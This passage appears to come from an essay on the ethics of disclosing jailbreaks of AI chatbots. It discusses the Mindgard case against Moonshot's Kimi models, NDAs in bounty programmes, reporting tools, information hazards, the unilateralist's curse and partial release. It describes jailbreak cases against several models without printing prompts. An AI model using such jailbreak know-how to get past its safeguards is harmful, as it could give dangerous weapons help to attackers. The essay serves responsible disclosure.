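### Two emails to Moonshot

In July 2026 the security firm Mindgard got two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to give advice on biological weapons and assassinations. The news site bdnews24 retells the BBC's report in *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026). Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again a week later, and published its findings on 12 September. Mindgard says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment that month. Moonshot, which has begun an internal review, told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was talking to Mindgard.

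Moonshot also told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in its own tests. That isn't much of an answer, since jailbreaks are meant to get past refusals. But according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*, Mindgard's researchers didn't establish whether the models' advice would work. Mindgard also sells AI security testing, so it benefits from the publicity.

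Mindgard waited 47 days, two days longer than CERT/CC normally gives a software company. Adevărul's *Un model AI dezvoltat de o companie chineză a oferit cercetătorilor informații* reports that Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said the company had told Moonshot before going public and had not revealed the essential details of the jailbreak. If Mindgard's account is right, a journalist's question got the response that two emails had not, without Mindgard having to give anyone a working prompt.

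The Kimi models are open-weight, though, so whatever the review finds, Moonshot can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

### Publishing as a last resort

A finder in Barton-Cooper's or Mindgard's position can make a reasonable argument for going public. Only the developer can repair its model, and it has ignored the finder. If the finder stays silent, the jailbreak keeps working and someone with worse intentions may discover it. Customers, journalists and legislators can pressure the developer only if they know about the problem.

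The philosopher Richard De George considered a similar problem in the early 1980s, when he asked when an engineer should blow the whistle on a dangerous product. He had in mind the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. He thought an employee may go public if three conditions hold:

- the product threatens serious harm to the public;
- she has reported the danger to her superior;
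- she has exhausted the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

In his view, she has a duty to go public if she also has documented evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to believe that doing so will bring the necessary change.

These conditions were partly about loyalty to an employer. The hobbyist doesn't work for the company behind the chatbot, so she needs no special excuse for saying that its safeguards fail. But publishing a working prompt endangers people outside the company, so it seems right to require all five conditions before she may publish one at all. If her evidence is weak or the company won't change anything, publishing the prompt endangers the public without benefiting them.

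The requirement of serious harm is hard to apply to publishing a prompt. An engineer who told newspapers about the Pinto's fuel tank did not cause more cars to catch fire. A prompt that gets a model to explain chemical weapons easily meets the requirement, but publishing it would increase the danger. When a developer ignores a flaw, the seriousness of that flaw strengthens the case for telling people about it but weakens the case for showing them how to use it.

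Barton-Cooper and Mindgard both reported to the developer first. The hobbyist in the clinic case didn't, so she can't call her post a last resort.

It is harder to say when a finder has exhausted the reporting channels. One unanswered email isn't enough, because emails easily go astray. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they needed personal contacts at the companies to get attention for their findings, and most finders have none. It would be unfair to expect a hobbyist to reach a company's board, but she can write a second time, try a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and contact a government body such as the AI Security Institute. None of this takes much effort, and a few weeks should be enough to see whether anyone responds.

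A finder who refuses to sign an NDA can still report a jailbreak privately if she can email the company outside its bounty programme. She would lose the payment, but the company would have the report. If the company won't read anything until she signs an NDA, it is responsible for closing that channel.

Careful records and a credible witness would meet the evidence condition. Defenders of free release are most likely to overlook the last condition, a real prospect of improvement.

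### Whether a silent company would react to a post

A company that has ignored private reports may also ignore a public post. In the earlier example of the careless company, 2% of attackers already had the jailbreak. Staying silent for a year caused 7.3 units of harm, and posting the prompt caused 3, assuming the company fixed the problem within three days of the post. If the company does nothing, every attacker has the prompt for a year, and the harm rises to 365 units.

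Even a 5% chance of that raises the expected harm of posting to about 21, nearly three times the harm of staying silent. To justify posting on these figures, she would have to be almost 99% sure that the company would react, and its lack of response so far is a reason to be less sure.

She could instead announce that the safeguards fail and that the company hasn't answered her. This gives attackers a hint, so suppose it raises the share who have the jailbreak from 2% to 3%. If the publicity has a 50% chance of leading to a fix within 30 days, the expected harm is about 5.9, which is lower than if she stays silent. If the chance of a fix is below about 36%, even the announcement has a higher expected harm than silence.

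These figures are invented, and they leave out some benefits of an announcement, which might lead a business to switch to a safer chatbot or a legislator to ask why nobody at the company answers email. But the figures show why an ignored report is a better reason to make an announcement than to publish the prompt. The announcement risks much less if the finder turns out to be wrong about the company.

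Mindgard couldn't expect existing copies of Kimi to be fixed, but it could hope to influence Moonshot's next model and warn businesses considering the current models. To do this, it needed to publish its results but not the jailbreak.

### When the prompt itself might be justified

A finder might still have a case for publishing the prompt if the company publicly denies that the jailbreak exists, nobody credible will examine her evidence, and the prompt can't do much damage. Suppose a bank says that customers can't get its chatbot to use racist language, and she has a prompt that shows they can. If she published it, anyone could check her claim, and an attacker would gain almost nothing. But a jailbreak like this barely meets the condition of serious harm, so it would be odd to call publishing it a last resort.

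The case for publishing a jailbreak is also stronger if attackers are already using the same prompt widely and the company won't act. Publishing it then gives attackers little and may help other businesses block it in their own products. The researcher would need evidence of this wide use, such as copies of the prompt on several criminal forums. Even then, she could give the prompt to those businesses privately.

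Neither exception covers a universal jailbreak for weapons or hacking that only the finder is known to have. If the company ignores her report, she may name the company, give the dates of her emails and publish how often the jailbreak worked, but she should still keep the prompt private.

### What developers gain from NDAs

Developers have two good reasons to ask for confidentiality. They need time to build and test a defence, and they need to control the dangerous answers that a jailbreak produces. An embargo gives them that time, but the answers may need to stay secret for much longer.

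These reasons support a fairly limited NDA. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the current ones go much further. Anthropic's weapons bounty bars participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without its express consent. OpenAI's terms are just as broad: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." A participant might therefore need permission to say that she found a jailbreak and the company fixed it, although this information would be useful to customers and legislators and would probably not help a terrorist.

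A broad NDA may also stop the hobbyist from warning the rival, and the first company has little commercial reason to do so. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share such reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged an information-sharing agreement between members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The agreement could fill this gap, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much the companies use it.

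Secrecy also makes it harder to challenge a company's grading. If the company decides that a serious jailbreak is minor, it can pay less and delay the repair, and the finder can't ask anyone else to judge. When OpenAI announced a biological bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that participants had no recourse if the company rejected their submission. Most of them hadn't taken part, so their complaints are better evidence of why finders stay away than of how OpenAI treats them, but they still matter because a bounty doesn't work if skilled people avoid it.

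Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic's cyber programme is more open than its weapons bounty because of outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension, not because hacking is less dangerous. The timing fits, but the company could also have a sensible reason to be stricter about weapons. Defenders can patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model has found, whereas no similar fix protects people from a chemical weapon. That justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret, but it doesn't explain why a finder can't mention a jailbreak that no longer works.

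Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let NDAs continue to cover full prompts and harmful answers. Once the company had fixed the jailbreak or a reasonable period had passed, the finder could describe her work in general terms. She could also warn governments and other affected developers. This would address both of the developers' good reasons for NDAs, and a company that refused would need to explain what else it wanted to protect.

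Someone who has signed one of the broader NDAs is in a harder position than someone who refused. She promised to keep quiet, probably in return for a chance of payment, and she knew the terms. Disappointment over her grade doesn't justify breaking that promise. She would have a much better reason to break it if the company left a mass-casualty jailbreak open for months, but she would only need to tell a government body or the other developers.

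### Permission to test

Someone who finds a jailbreak may avoid official channels because reporting it usually means admitting to breaking the terms of use. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, says people keep some flaws secret because they fear a ban or prosecution. Others post their methods on X, or tell only one company about a jailbreak that might affect many.

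In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and others asked AI developers to protect researchers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits. Protecting accounts matters because a finder who loses her account can't check whether the company has fixed the flaw she found. In 2025 Longpre and more than 30 others extended the proposal, asking AI companies to give outsiders permission to probe their models and a way to disclose flaws publicly.

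Safe harbour would remove one good reason for posting anonymously or telling nobody, but companies could still ignore reports. The protection would also depend on who defines good faith. If a company protects only finders who follow its disclosure policy, and the policy requires permanent silence, safe harbour becomes another way to enforce the NDA. A company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors. This matters most for sexual images of children, where possessing the evidence can itself be a crime. Only one of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared gave people reporting flaws guidance about such material.

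### One report for every affected company

Even a finder willing to report everywhere faces a lot of paperwork. One form in the survey has 53 fields, while one of OpenAI's has seven, and companies and coordinators classify flaws differently. If the hobbyist's jailbreak affects five chatbots, she may have to write five different reports, and many people would stop after sending one.

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, a free online form, to solve this problem. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Finders first state whether the flaw has already hurt anyone, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form directs people with such material to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. Everyone else sees only the questions relevant to their case. Six answers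 are compulsory, and finders can fill in up to 30 fields.

The form then produces a machine-readable report in a standard format. The finder can download it and send it herself, or have FLARE-AI send it to recipients she chooses from dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases. If she names a particular model, the system suggests recipients. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy, so there is no central store of unfixed jailbreaks to steal.

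A finder with a dangerous prompt would still need to be careful, because the suggested recipients include incident databases, some of which publish what they receive. If she pasted in the full prompt and accepted every suggestion, she might accidentally make it public. She could avoid this by sending the prompt only to the affected developers and a general description to everyone else. She should also tell the developers whether and when she plans to publish. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to decide what to handle first, yet only CERT/CC and Google ask for it on their forms.

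Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. It makes reporting easier, but that wouldn't have helped Barton-Cooper or Mindgard, because both had already sent their reports and received no answer.

### A clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, to take reports all year round and act as an intermediary between finders and developers. Specialists would grade each jailbreak by a shared standard, so a developer could no longer decide on its own that a finding was minor. The clearinghouse would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set an embargo long enough for a reasonable repair. After the embargo, the finder could publish the work with credit and receive a bounty funded by developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how many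 jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the repairs took.

The hobbyist would get most of the things she now has to choose between, including payment, recognition, a warning to the rival and the right to speak eventually, and she would have much less excuse for posting her prompt tonight.

The proposal has some weaknesses. Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers, so he may not be a neutral judge of how much outside testing the industry needs. The companies would fund the bounties and might threaten to stop if the clearinghouse embarrassed them. The clearinghouse would also check finders' identities, which could put off people who work under a pseudonym unless it promised to keep their names confidential. Unlike FLARE-AI, it would hold a collection of working jailbreaks, so it would need very good security.

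The clearinghouse would also have no power over a developer that refused to take part. Companies that already ignore reports are the least likely to join, and a company in Beijing may have little reason to answer to a body set up by its American competitors. But the clearinghouse could confirm that a jailbreak worked and announce that the developer had left it unfixed for 90 days. Moonshot answered Mindgard after a call from the BBC, and a respected clearinghouse might also get a reply for a hobbyist unknown to journalists.

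## Withholding, delay and partial release

Until a clearinghouse exists, hobbyists have to decide for themselves how much of a jailbreak to publish and when. They can usually show that the safeguards fail without publishing the part an attacker needs. But any partial release still gives attackers some information and withholds some from people who have a good reason to want it.

### What each option gives away

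The table sets out her main options, which she can also combine.

| Option | What defenders gain | What attackers can still infer | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying publication | Time to build and test a repair | Nothing, unless somebody leaks the finding or mentions the embargo | Everyone except the developer, until the date arrives |
| Redacting the report | An idea of what to test their own models for | Where to look, which may be enough for a skilled reader | Small companies that can't rebuild the jailbreak for testing |
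| Sharing it with vetted researchers | Independent checks and better defences | Little, unless a recipient leaks it | Students, hobbyists and others without a recognised employer |
| Publishing results without the method | Evidence for customers and legislators | That a jailbreak exists, and for which model | Researchers who want to check the claim |

Delay is the easiest choice to reverse. If the hobbyist waits a month, she can still publish, but she can't take back a prompt that people have copied. Waiting does harm when users could have protected themselves. Mysk's *Thoughts on Responsible Disclosure* (2026) explains why the makers of the privacy browser Psylo wouldn't wait for Apple to fix leaks that undermined it. Apple had taken about 13 months to fix a flaw, found by another team, that could expose the real address behind a Hide My Email alias. Anyone who had known could have stopped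 relying on the alias. Bystanders can rarely do much about a jailbreak, so a delay harms them less, but the 13-month wait is a good reason to set the publication date in advance.

Redaction works best when the missing part is hard to rebuild. Calif, the firm whose Java flaw leaked in November, published a write-up but held back its exploits for specific applications. Hackaday reports that each target needs a custom setup, so an attacker who reads the write-up still has skilled work to do. With a jailbreak, the missing part may be only a few paragraphs. When Pliny announced his June jailbreak of Fable 5, he named the kinds of technique he had combined and said which worked best, and Infobae reported this to a general audience the same week. Such a list would probably help an experienced attacker a lot.

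Sharing jailbreaks only with vetted researchers depends on choosing the right people. OpenAI's Daybreak programme faces the same problem, though it gives cybersecurity defenders access to powerful models rather than to jailbreaks. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, describes how Max Justicz, a startup's technology chief with a hobbyist's interest in security, joined by uploading a photo of his driving licence. In two hours, a model found a severe flaw in software used by Ubuntu, a popular operating system, and he reported it. A programme only for professionals might have turned him away, but asking for a photo of a driving licence won't stop a determined criminal. A collection of jailbreaks needs stricter rules than Daybreak because nobody can take back a prompt once someone has read it, whereas OpenAI can withdraw access to a model.

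Developers already publish some results without the method. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6, a public report on the model's risks, that the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, OpenAI says it reproduced the specific attacks and took measures against them. Customers can learn from this that the safeguards kept failing, without attackers learning more than that a jailbreak is possible.

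Outsiders can't check a count of jailbreaks without seeing them, so they have to take it on trust, which is harder when the source has something to sell. In *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for generative AI, claims 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. If the counts are right, Anthropic's safeguards improved a great deal, though 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it had finished testing. 0DIN also promotes its own scanning tool in the same post.

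### Information hazards

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), is the standard account of why true information can be dangerous. It defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that could cause harm or help somebody cause it. Several of its many categories of hazard correspond to parts of a jailbreak report.

A working jailbreak prompt is a data hazard, like the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, because its specific content is dangerous. The general technique is an idea hazard, because a skilled person may be able to fill in the details. Even announcing that a jailbreak exists can be an attention hazard, because it draws attention to something dangerous that others could already have known about. In a 1999 memo, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies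 kept worrying aloud about how easy they were to make.

Redaction removes the data hazard but not the other two. Even a redacted announcement can help an attacker, especially if he was unsure that a jailbreak existed. Suppose a criminal could make $20,000 from a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and thinks a $14,000 search, roughly the minimum that Timm and colleagues estimated, has an even chance of finding one. His expected return is $10,000, less than the search would cost, so he doesn't search. If a finder he believes then announces that she has one, he might raise his estimate to 90%. His expected return would then be $18,000, enough to justify the search. If everybody already knew the model was weak, he would learn almost nothing from the same announcement.

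A jailbreak that is an information hazard may still be worth publishing, because the information may prevent more harm than it causes. The term is most useful when applied to each part of a jailbreak report separately, since the hobbyist may have good reason to publish one part and withhold another.

### The jailbreak that Pliny kept back

Pliny the Liberator posted his GPT-4o jailbreak within hours of the model's presentation, but in July 2026 he said he was withholding a universal jailbreak for a disclosure period. He doubted that publishing it would add any danger, but feared that doing so would lead to more bans on models. This account comes from a repost of his statement. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that the jailbreak worked or reported what happened when the disclosure period ended.

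His fear was reasonable. The US government had lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 only on 30 June. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 around the same time and said it was working with the government on a repeatable process for future releases. Some people also blamed Pliny for the June ban. 0DIN called his viral post the "proximate cause", although Axios's account of that week points to Amazon's report instead.

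Pliny waited more because of how officials might react than because of what attackers might do. A ban that takes a useful model away from millions of people is a harm, so even on his own view the jailbreak was an information hazard. But keeping the prompt private does little to prevent a ban. In June the government acted on a finding that the public had never seen. An official who hears that somebody has a universal jailbreak may be just as alarmed without the prompt, and outsiders who can't see it can't show that the jailbreak is less serious than it sounds. If Pliny wanted to avoid an overreaction, he could have reported the jailbreak privately to the developer, with evidence of what it did and didn't add to an attacker's abilities.

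It is also uncomfortable for a finder to hide a weakness because he dislikes what an elected government might do about it. He may be right that the response would be foolish, but officials can't learn to respond sensibly to evidence they never see.

A disclosure period is useful only if the developer has the report and is working on a fix. If Pliny had told the developer, he was roughly following coordinated disclosure, and his doubts about the danger hardly matter. But the jailbreak would have been just as usable after the period as before it if he had told nobody.

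Withholding the July jailbreak also made Pliny's claim harder to test. In June, Anthropic had disputed his claims about Fable 5, saying the examples he posted didn't prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Without examples, nobody could dispute the July jailbreak in the same way. He could have asked a university researcher or a government tester to try the jailbreak and report whether it worked.

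### Ten people with the same jailbreak

Pliny could keep back only his own copy. Suppose ten people have found the same jailbreak, and publishing it would do more harm than good. All of them mean well and judge carefully, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that release would be beneficial. Each stays quiet with probability 0.9, so the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

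The jailbreak therefore has a 65% chance of becoming public, even though each finder is right nine times out of ten. The chance would be 41% with five finders and 88% with twenty.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem. When any member of a group can act alone, the group ends up doing whatever its most optimistic member thinks best. The paper compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

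The opposite mistake, withholding a jailbreak that would be beneficial to publish, almost never happens. If each of ten finders has a 10% chance of wrongly judging such a release harmful, all ten would hold back only once in ten billion cases. If every finder had a veto instead, the group would almost never publish a harmful jailbreak but would block 65% of the beneficial releases. Requiring at least six of the ten to agree would work much better than either rule. The group would then release about one in 6,800 harmful jailbreaks and withhold about one in 600 beneficial ones.

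Finders who don't know each other can't vote on whether to publish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that each person should talk to the others where possible, correct for probably being unusually optimistic if they are willing to act alone, or defer to the group. If ten finders each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly publishing, the chance that at least one does so is 65%. To lower that to 10%, each would have to cut their own chance of error to about 1%. In practice, a finder should publish something dangerous only if the case for it still looks strong after she has allowed for her own likely optimism.

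### Whether the finders judge independently

The 65% figure depends on each person's mistakes being independent of the others', which is unlikely for people who read the same forums. If all ten always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a harmful release would be only 10%.

In practice, finders probably share some of their mistakes. Suppose a false rumour says half the time that the jailbreak is already public, and each finder then has a 19% chance of wrongly publishing. The rest of the time, the chance is 1%. Each finder still makes a mistake 10% of the time on average, but the chance that at least one of them publishes falls to about 49%. Shared mistakes also make a vote less reliable, because people who believe the same rumour will tend to vote the same way.

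Competition can push the risk above 65%. If the hobbyist thinks nine other people are about to post, she may post first to get the credit, even if she would have waited as the only finder.

The PHP flaws leaked in October 2026 through several parties, some of whom wrongly believed there was no embargo. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* describes a self-employed consultant who was among the first to post about the flaws, hoping to alert people who needed to update quickly. The consultant's contact had said there was no embargo, having been told so by someone else. Chainguard, a software security company, released a fix more than six hours early. Its chief executive said he had talked to several other researchers first, but he notified the group handling the flaws only after the release. PHP's developers had to bring their announcement forward by a day.

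Nobody in that account seems to have wanted to help attackers, but the case shows why sharing a jailbreak with more vetted researchers adds risk even if all of them are honest. Each recipient needs to know the terms, and anyone thinking of publishing early should ask the people who set the date.

### Whether deference entrenches silence

A defender of free release can object that many people who know about a jailbreak stay quiet for their own reasons. Some have signed NDAs, some work for the developer, and criminals want the jailbreak to keep working. If a hobbyist deciding whether to publish takes their silence as opposition, she will defer to the people whose interests differ most from the public's. Whistleblowers have often been right when nearly everyone else who knew stayed silent.

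Well-meaning finders can also mislead each other by staying silent. If ten people find the same jailbreak, all of them might privately think that publishing it is right, yet each might hold back because the other nine have. Each mistakes the others' silence for agreement that the jailbreak should be withheld.

This is a good objection to staying silent by default, but it doesn't justify acting without advice. The hobbyist can ignore people who have a stake in secrecy and ask two or three who don't, including someone who usually disagrees with her. She can also set a date for reconsidering, so that a delay doesn't become permanent through neglect.

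The case for a researcher deferring to others also depends on what she wants to publish. Wrongly announcing that a company's safeguards fail usually does limited harm, and a rule that silenced all such announcements would protect many careless companies. She should need much more agreement before publishing a prompt that helps people make a biological weapon, because the harm from a mistake may be enormous and permanent.

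### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists have already tried to publish results while withholding the method, and it didn't go well. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it didn't spread easily between humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

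In December 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that both journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. Health officials and researchers who needed the details were to get them privately. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but the pause lasted about a year.

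The plan failed largely because no system existed for deciding who should get the details or for delivering them. Laboratories in many countries had reason to look for the same changes in wild viruses, and export controls made it difficult to send them restricted information. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February, mostly flu experts, preferred publishing the full papers after a delay. In March, the US board reviewed revised versions and voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. It explained that the revised papers didn't appear to enable immediate misuse and that the details could help countries watch for dangerous strains. Both papers appeared in full by June.

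One of the dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained that the government had arranged the March meeting to favour publication. Whether or not he was right, the 18 members had read the same papers and heard the same briefings, so their votes were not independent.

The dispute shows only that redaction is hard to arrange at the last minute, though it is sometimes treated as proof that redaction doesn't work. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, so the idea was public before the board gave its advice, and the argument made it famous. Redaction is easier for a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot, because the developer needs the prompt most and is easy to identify. A few rivals and government testers may need it too, and the hobbyist can arrange to share it with all of them before she says anything in public. A jailbreak of an open-weight model is closer to the flu case,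 because hundreds of companies may run copies and some will be hard to find.

A health laboratory could also use the details in the flu papers to recognise a dangerous virus in a sick bird, a kind of benefit that jailbreak prompts usually lack.

### Claiming credit without publishing

Someone who finds a jailbreak and waits to publish it risks losing the credit to someone who publishes first. Scientists had this problem long before computers. In 1610 Galileo sent out a scrambled sentence announcing what he had seen around Saturn, so that he could unscramble it later and prove he was first. Kepler tried to solve it and wrongly concluded that Galileo had discovered two moons of Mars.

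A cryptographic hash does the same job much better. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Anyone can compute the string from the file, but nobody can feasibly work backwards to the file or make a different file with the same string. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. The hobbyist could use one as follows:

1. She writes a file containing the prompt, the models she tested, her results, the date and her name or pseudonym.
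2. She adds a long random string to the file, so that nobody can guess a short prompt and check the guess against the hash.
3. She computes the hash and posts it somewhere that records the time independently, such as a public timestamping service.
4. After the fix, she releases the file, and anyone can compute the hash and see that it matches.

Posting a file's hash proves only that the file existed by the date of the post. The jailbreak in the file may not work or be serious, and the person who posted the hash may have copied the jailbreak from a friend. Somebody else may also have found it earlier without posting anything. A dishonest finder could post hashes of fifty guesses and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right, so readers should ask to see every hash the finder posted.

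If the prompt has to stay secret permanently, readers can't check it against the published hash, because they would need the whole file and even a lightly redacted copy gives a different result. The researcher can get round this by hashing the prompt and a harmless summary separately, each with its own random string. She would later release the summary to everyone and show the prompt only to the developer or an independent tester, who could confirm publicly that the prompt matched its hash and that it worked.

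Attackers can learn nothing from the hash itself, but a post labelled "hash of my universal jailbreak for Fable 5" still reveals that the jailbreak exists. If that would prompt people to search for it, the researcher can post the hash without explanation and say what it was after the fix. She would get less attention until then, so this method better suits people who want credit than people who want an audience.

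### Applying the options to three jailbreaks

Amazon's finding about Fable 5 is probably the closest real example of a narrow jailbreak with no uplift. Resilient Cyber reports that Amazon found the same behaviour in every leading model it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Amazon's own. This is better evidence for Anthropic's claim of no uplift than Anthropic's tests were, because Amazon had raised the alarm.

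If other chatbots will produce the same output without any trick, the finder should report the jailbreak and wait a few weeks while the developer checks whether the technique opens up anything worse. If it doesn't, she can publish it in full, because attackers gain nothing and other researchers can see for themselves how minor it is. Redaction could even do harm, because a jailbreak of a famous model sounds much worse when readers can't see that other chatbots give the same output to an ordinary request. She should include results from other models and, for hacking, a severity score. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum has released the first version of a shared framework for grading such jailbreaks.

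If the developer has already fixed a universal jailbreak, the finder can publish her results, the general class of technique and the time the developer took to respond. This gives her credit and lets customers judge the company. Before she releases the prompt too, she needs to know how thorough the fix is. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, even the best defence let through more altered attempts than familiar ones. The AI Security Institute's repeated successes against GPT-5.6 also suggest that blocking the reported attacks can leave others working.

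Before publishing a jailbreak prompt that a developer has patched, a researcher should try altered versions of it and test it on other companies' models. If the variants fail everywhere, publishing the prompt adds little danger and lets outsiders check the fix. If some still work, she should give the prompt to the affected developers and vetted researchers and leave it out of the public report. Either way, she should withhold any dangerous answers the chatbot gave.

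Someone who finds a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model with dangerous biological knowledge should withhold both the prompt and the answers indefinitely, because nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded. Transluce's exception for such cases also lets it give developers more detail than the public. The finder should tell the developer, the companies that host the model and a government body with biological expertise. The hosts may decide to stop offering the model.

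A defender of free release can reply that attackers will get round an open-weight model's safeguards anyway. Criminals already sell chatbots with no safeguards, some probably built on open-weight models. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (2026) describes one called Luciferus, which costs $22 to $75 a month. The security firm Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that it runs on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen. The cheapest version of Luciferus produced code for a simple program that controls somebody else's computer, though Sophos didn't check whether the code worked.

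If criminals can rent a similar chatbot for biology, publishing one more jailbreak adds less risk. But a chatbot that can write simple malware can't necessarily give useful help with a pathogen. This is at most a reason to think that publication might do little extra harm, and publication still doesn't give anyone a benefit they couldn't get from a private report.

It is harder to decide whether to announce even the result. A public warning could lead hospitals and universities to stop using the model and push the developer to be more careful with the next one. It could also encourage people to download the current model before it disappears. If the model's safeguards are already widely known to be weak, attackers learn little from the warning, and the finder should probably publish it without the biological details. If hardly anyone knows that the model has this knowledge, she should first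 warn the developer, hosts and government, and ask people with biological expertise whether a public warning is worth the attention it would attract.
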